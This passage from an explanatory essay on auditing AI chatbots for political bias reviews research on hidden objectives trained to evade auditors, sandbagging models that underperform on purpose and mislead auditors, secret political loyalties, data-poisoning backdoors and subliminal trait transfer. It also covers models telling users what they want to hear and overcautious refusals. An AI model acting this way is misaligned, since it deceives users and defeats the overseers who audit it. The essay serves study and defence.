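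With no information about the questioner, all six models gave answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most. Adding the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" lowered that share to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. When the questioner identified as a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to between 85% and 93%.

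Törnberg and Schimmel think the models already assume a left-leaning questioner when the questioner isn't identified. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. When asked which answer that person wanted, they chose the one Democrats prefer 75% of the time. Introducing the questioner as an AI researcher from a university changed the results by no more than 5 points.

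The researchers repeated the main test three more times, and the random variation was about a fifth of the average shift towards conservative answers, so chance can't explain the shift. But the added sentence may also act as an instruction to answer like a conservative, which the researchers accept is probably part of the effect. The models' statements about what a questioner wants are no more reliable than their stated reasons for refusing. The shift to the left was smaller partly because the answers already matched the Democrats' on three-quarters of the questions, which left little room to move further. The study covers only American politics.

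A political test therefore measures how a model responds to a certain kind of questioner, which may differ from how it responds to ordinary users. This also complicates comparisons between languages. A question in simplified Chinese suggests that the questioner lives in mainland China, and a model might describe the government more favourably to suit what such a person would probably want to hear. This could partly explain the gap that Waight and colleagues link to state media, although nobody seems to have tested it.

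An investigator could test whether a model is adapting to its audience by varying the questioner's stated identity and the language separately. For example, a teacher in Beijing, a student in Taipei and a journalist in London could each ask who Liu Xiaobo was, once in Chinese and once in English. If the answers depend on the person and hardly on the language, the model is probably adapting to its audience. If it refuses all three in both languages, adaptation is an unlikely cause.

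## What cannot be settled without the weights

Well-designed questions can show that a chatbot adapts to its audience or refuses to discuss one country's dissidents. But they may miss a behaviour that nobody thinks to ask about, and outsiders can't tell how often this happens because they don't have a full list of the model's behaviours to check against. Researchers have therefore planted hidden behaviours in models and had other people look for them with different kinds of access.

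### Searching for a planted objective

In the best-known experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that predict during post-training which answers people will prefer. They taught the model to exploit some of these flaws, then trained it to hide this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing anything about its training.

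The three teams with the weights and the training data all discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways and examined its internal activity with sparse autoencoders, the kind of tool that Movva and colleagues used on preference pairs. *AI Deception* (2025) treats these three approaches as complementary.

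This experiment is only limited evidence for the value of the weights. Three teams received the weights and the training data together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, and only one team worked without either. The training data was also unusually revealing because it included documents about reward models. A search would find much less in the training data of a chatbot trained on a few hundred refusals.

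### Comparing methods of auditing

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the search thousands of times. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to confess. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

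| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat normally | 35.5% |
| Also have the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Also have the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Also supply the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Also push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but the best results came from methods that didn't use that activity. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

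The three best methods still require control over the exact text the model receives, which many commercial chatbots don't allow. Someone using a company's website is therefore closer to the first row of the table. Anyone with a downloaded model can use all the methods, so having the weights can help even an investigator who never examines the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't give the agent the training data, so their results don't show how much searching it would have added.

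For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. None of five standard questioning methods detected the loyalty when the auditors didn't know which politician the models favoured. When the auditors did know, the best method succeeded 17% of the time. People who study Chinese models have an advantage because they already know which government and which subjects to ask about. A bias towards one of a company's investors would be much harder to find.

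Access to the weights doesn't guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a team examine five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. Using questions and measurements of the models' internal activity, the team classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three that weren't underperforming. When the team could also train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing. The models' builders had given some of them odd habits to mislead the auditors, which ordinary developers have less reason to do.

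### The case against relying on questions alone

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to see inside a system and know how its developer built it. They point out that auditors who can only ask questions can't study a model separately from the filters around it, which is the difficulty with a refusal about Liu Xiaobo. The results also depend on which questions the auditors choose, and a developer that knows the questions in advance can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

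They illustrate what internal access adds with a model that tells liberals and conservatives what they want to hear. Questioning can uncover examples of this behavior but can't rule it out, because the next question might reveal another. An auditor with internal access can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier can't do it, the model probably isn't adapting to the user's politics. The same test would help check Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation for the left-leaning answers they recorded, since an auditor could look for signs that the model assumes its questioner is liberal.

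Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, methods and the results of internal tests. This information can help trace a problem to a deliberate choice, so it matters more than the weights in judging whether someone intended a result.

The main objection is that wider access could leak valuable models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run tests on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work at its offices under confidentiality agreements, as inspectors and accountants do in other industries. These measures would reduce the risk of leaks, but they require the developer's cooperation, and a company hiding a political restriction has little reason to cooperate.

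*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Asking the system questions tests it as people use it, works on any kind of model, and is easy to repeat. An audit of R1's weights alone, for example, would miss anything DeepSeek adds on its website.

Asking a model questions can also reveal biases that no document mentions. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. This comparison is enough to show a bias and needed no special access, but it doesn't show whether the bias came from post-training, optimistic articles about Anthropic in the corpus, or something else.

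### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even access to all the training data may not settle where a bias came from, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but it chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Cloud and colleagues also transmitted harmful tendencies this way.

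The usual explanation is that a small training step on any of the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. This argument assumes both models start from the same weights, and the effect mostly fails when they don't. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student built on Alibaba's Qwen trained on numbers written by an OLMo model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 1.2% of the time after training, compared with 2.0% before.

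*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning strictly requires a shared starting point. Later experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* are evidence against this, although the effect between different models was usually tiny. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students preferred the chosen animal more than any student in a control group, with a median gain of about 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were pretrained on their data in a different order, the figure was 19%, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

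The training method also affects whether a student model picks up its teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened only with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small add-on, and not when all of the model's weights were adjusted. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) has since corrected this, showing that full training also passes on the preference when it uses far more data. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully trained student did so only 3% of the time.

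An investigator who tests a model without the system prompt used in its training might also find almost no sign of a trait. One of Nief and colleagues' student models mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when it had its training prompt, but in only 12.9% when it had no system prompt.

Ordinary prose can also carry a preference. Gisler and colleagues had a model that preferred dolphins paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and other models checked that the meaning stayed the same. Student models trained on these paraphrases preferred dolphins 19 percentage points more often than those trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The gain was 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

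None of these studies passed on a refusal to discuss Chinese politics, and a preference for dolphins is presumably easier to change than such a refusal. The effect also requires closely related models, which limits the danger. DeepSeek built R1's distilled versions on other companies' models, so R1's restrictions probably couldn't have reached them easily through unrelated text. The risk is greater when a company trains a new model on text from an earlier version of the same model. In that case, a data summary that names the model that wrote the text could be more useful than the text itself. It makes sense, as Gisler and colleagues suggest, to record which model wrote the data and to test that model for bias.

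*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training data can also pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, though standard tests of the finished model can catch the problem. Even when an investigator can identify the harmful examples, their share of the data is a poor guide to their effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one 5% subset of a harmful dataset led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another of the same size led to only 20%.

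### What a random sample misses

A short calculation shows how easily a random sample misses rare material. Suppose someone has planted 250 documents in a corpus of one billion, and an investigator draws 500,000 at random. The sample will contain 0.125 planted documents on average, and the chance that it contains none is:

- (1 − 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000)^500,000 ≈ 0.88

The investigator would therefore miss all of them about 88% of the time, or 96% of the time in a corpus of 3.2 billion documents, the size of OLMo 2's. The investigator would need a sample of about 12 million to have a 95% chance of drawing even one planted document from the billion, and would then have to recognise that document as suspicious.

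The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text plus a few planted documents. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. This worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Because the number needed hardly grew with the corpus, the documents are harder to find by sampling in a larger corpus.

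Changing a model's opinion of Liu Xiaobo may take many more documents than making it produce gibberish. Further training on clean text also weakened a similar hidden behaviour.

Searching the whole corpus with a tool such as infini-gram would find all 250 documents if the investigator knew a phrase they share. This works badly for a secret trigger, because the investigator doesn't know what to search for. The investigator could instead look for odd phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents, but a large corpus contains a huge number of these, most of them harmless.

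Sampling is much more useful for post-training data, where suspect examples may make up a larger share. Lamerton and Roger had a model rate 100 random conversations from each of their datasets for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When about 3% was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was, which would still be enough to prompt a closer look. That 3% is about 125,000 times the share in the example of 250 documents in a billion.

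All of this requires the data, and membership inference is too unreliable to replace it.

### What the weights add

Having the weights can help to show where a restriction is and what caused it, but not whether anyone intended it.

| Question | Without the weights | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Is the restriction in the model or in the service around it? | Compare the same model on several services, if there are any | Run the model privately |
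| Does the model have information that it won't give? | Ask indirect questions | Also train it briefly on correct answers to similar questions |
| Could certain text have caused the bias? | Compare answers with a corpus, or across languages | Train copies with and without the text |
| Did someone intend the restriction? | Look for policies, instructions and records | Nothing more |

The second row draws on Taylor and colleagues' finding that a single correct example was enough to make each of their underperforming models show its full ability. If a chatbot's answer is that it has no information about Liu Xiaobo, an investigator could train a copy on correct answers about a few other dissidents, then ask it about him. If the copy gives facts about him that weren't in the examples, the original had the information. The training must use similar questions, because Taylor and colleagues found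 that examples from unrelated tasks didn't work. If the copy still gives no facts about him, the original may lack the information, or the training may have failed.

The weights can even help find a trait nobody suspected. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that a teacher model's trait affects all its output in much the same way, while the skills in that output vary by task. They have the teacher write several datasets, such as numbers and code, and train a separate copy of the original model on each. They then look for a change in the weights that is nearly the same in every copy.

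Suppose there are three copies, and two directions in which training has changed their weights:

| Direction | Changes in the three copies | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1 | 0.0067 | 150 |
| Skill | 2, 6, 10 | 6 | 10.7 | 0.56 |

The change linked to the skill is six times larger on average, but dividing by the variance makes the consistent change stand out. The investigator then exaggerates that change in a copy of the model and reads the copy's answers. In the tests, the teacher's favourite animal began to appear in these copies' answers to unrelated questions.

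Egan and colleagues warn that the calculation always produces some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. They tested the method on animal preferences in one fairly small model. It also requires the original model's weights and a lot of the teacher's output, which an outsider will rarely have for a commercial chatbot.

The weights don't record anyone's reasons for a restriction. An investigator might find that a model's internal activity changes sharply whenever Liu Xiaobo's name appears, and that suppressing this change makes the model talk about him freely. That would be strong evidence of a restriction inside the model. But the same activity could result from refusals that the company's staff wrote, refusals copied from another chatbot, or an overcautious safety rule, and only evidence about the people involved can distinguish these causes.

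### How to word a finding

Because the four claims need different evidence, a finding should make clear which of them it covers. A single word can claim too much. "Refuses" describes what a model does, but to many readers "censors" also implies that someone intended it. An investigator can write up a result in four steps:

1. State what the model did, with its version, the service, the language, the date and the number of questions. Then list which of the four claims the finding makes.
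2. Give the evidence for each claim separately, and say so where there is none.
3. Name the other explanations that the evidence doesn't rule out.
4. Say what result or document would show that the finding is wrong.

Heron is an invented chatbot from a company in mainland China that keeps the model's weights and training corpus private. An investigator turns web search off and asks Heron 50 questions in English about jailed Chinese dissidents and 50 matching questions about dissidents elsewhere. Heron refuses 46 of the first set and 3 of the second, a difference of 86 percentage points with a margin of error of about 10 points. When asked who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, it names Liu Xiaobo. The company's data summary mentions Common Crawl, and its user agreement forbids users to bypass its filter for content that damages the state's honour.

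| Claim | Evidence | Other explanations | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about Liu is in the corpus | Common Crawl has pages about him, and Heron can name him | The service gave Heron the answer in hidden instructions | A search of the full corpus that finds nothing about him |
| Heron was trained on such text | It names him with web search off | The same hidden instructions | Training records that show the developer left out all such text |
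| Training data caused the refusals | None | A filter or a system prompt | The finding doesn't make this claim |
| Someone intended the refusals | The user agreement, and the gap between Chinese and other dissidents | An overcautious safety rule, or refusals copied from another model | Company records that trace the refusals to an accident |

A headline such as "Chinese propaganda taught Heron to censor dissidents" would claim that particular training text caused the refusals, for which there is no evidence at all. A better version would be:

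On 1 December 2026, Heron's website refused 46 of 50 English questions about jailed Chinese dissidents and 3 of 50 matching questions about dissidents elsewhere. Heron named Liu Xiaobo in reply to an indirect question, so it probably learned about him in training. The company's user agreement and the pattern of refusals suggest a deliberate restriction, but an overcautious safety rule could also explain them. The tests don't show whether the refusals come from the model or from a filter.

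This wording also makes the finding easy to update. If the company released Heron's weights, for example, the investigator could ask a private copy the same questions and rewrite only the last sentence.
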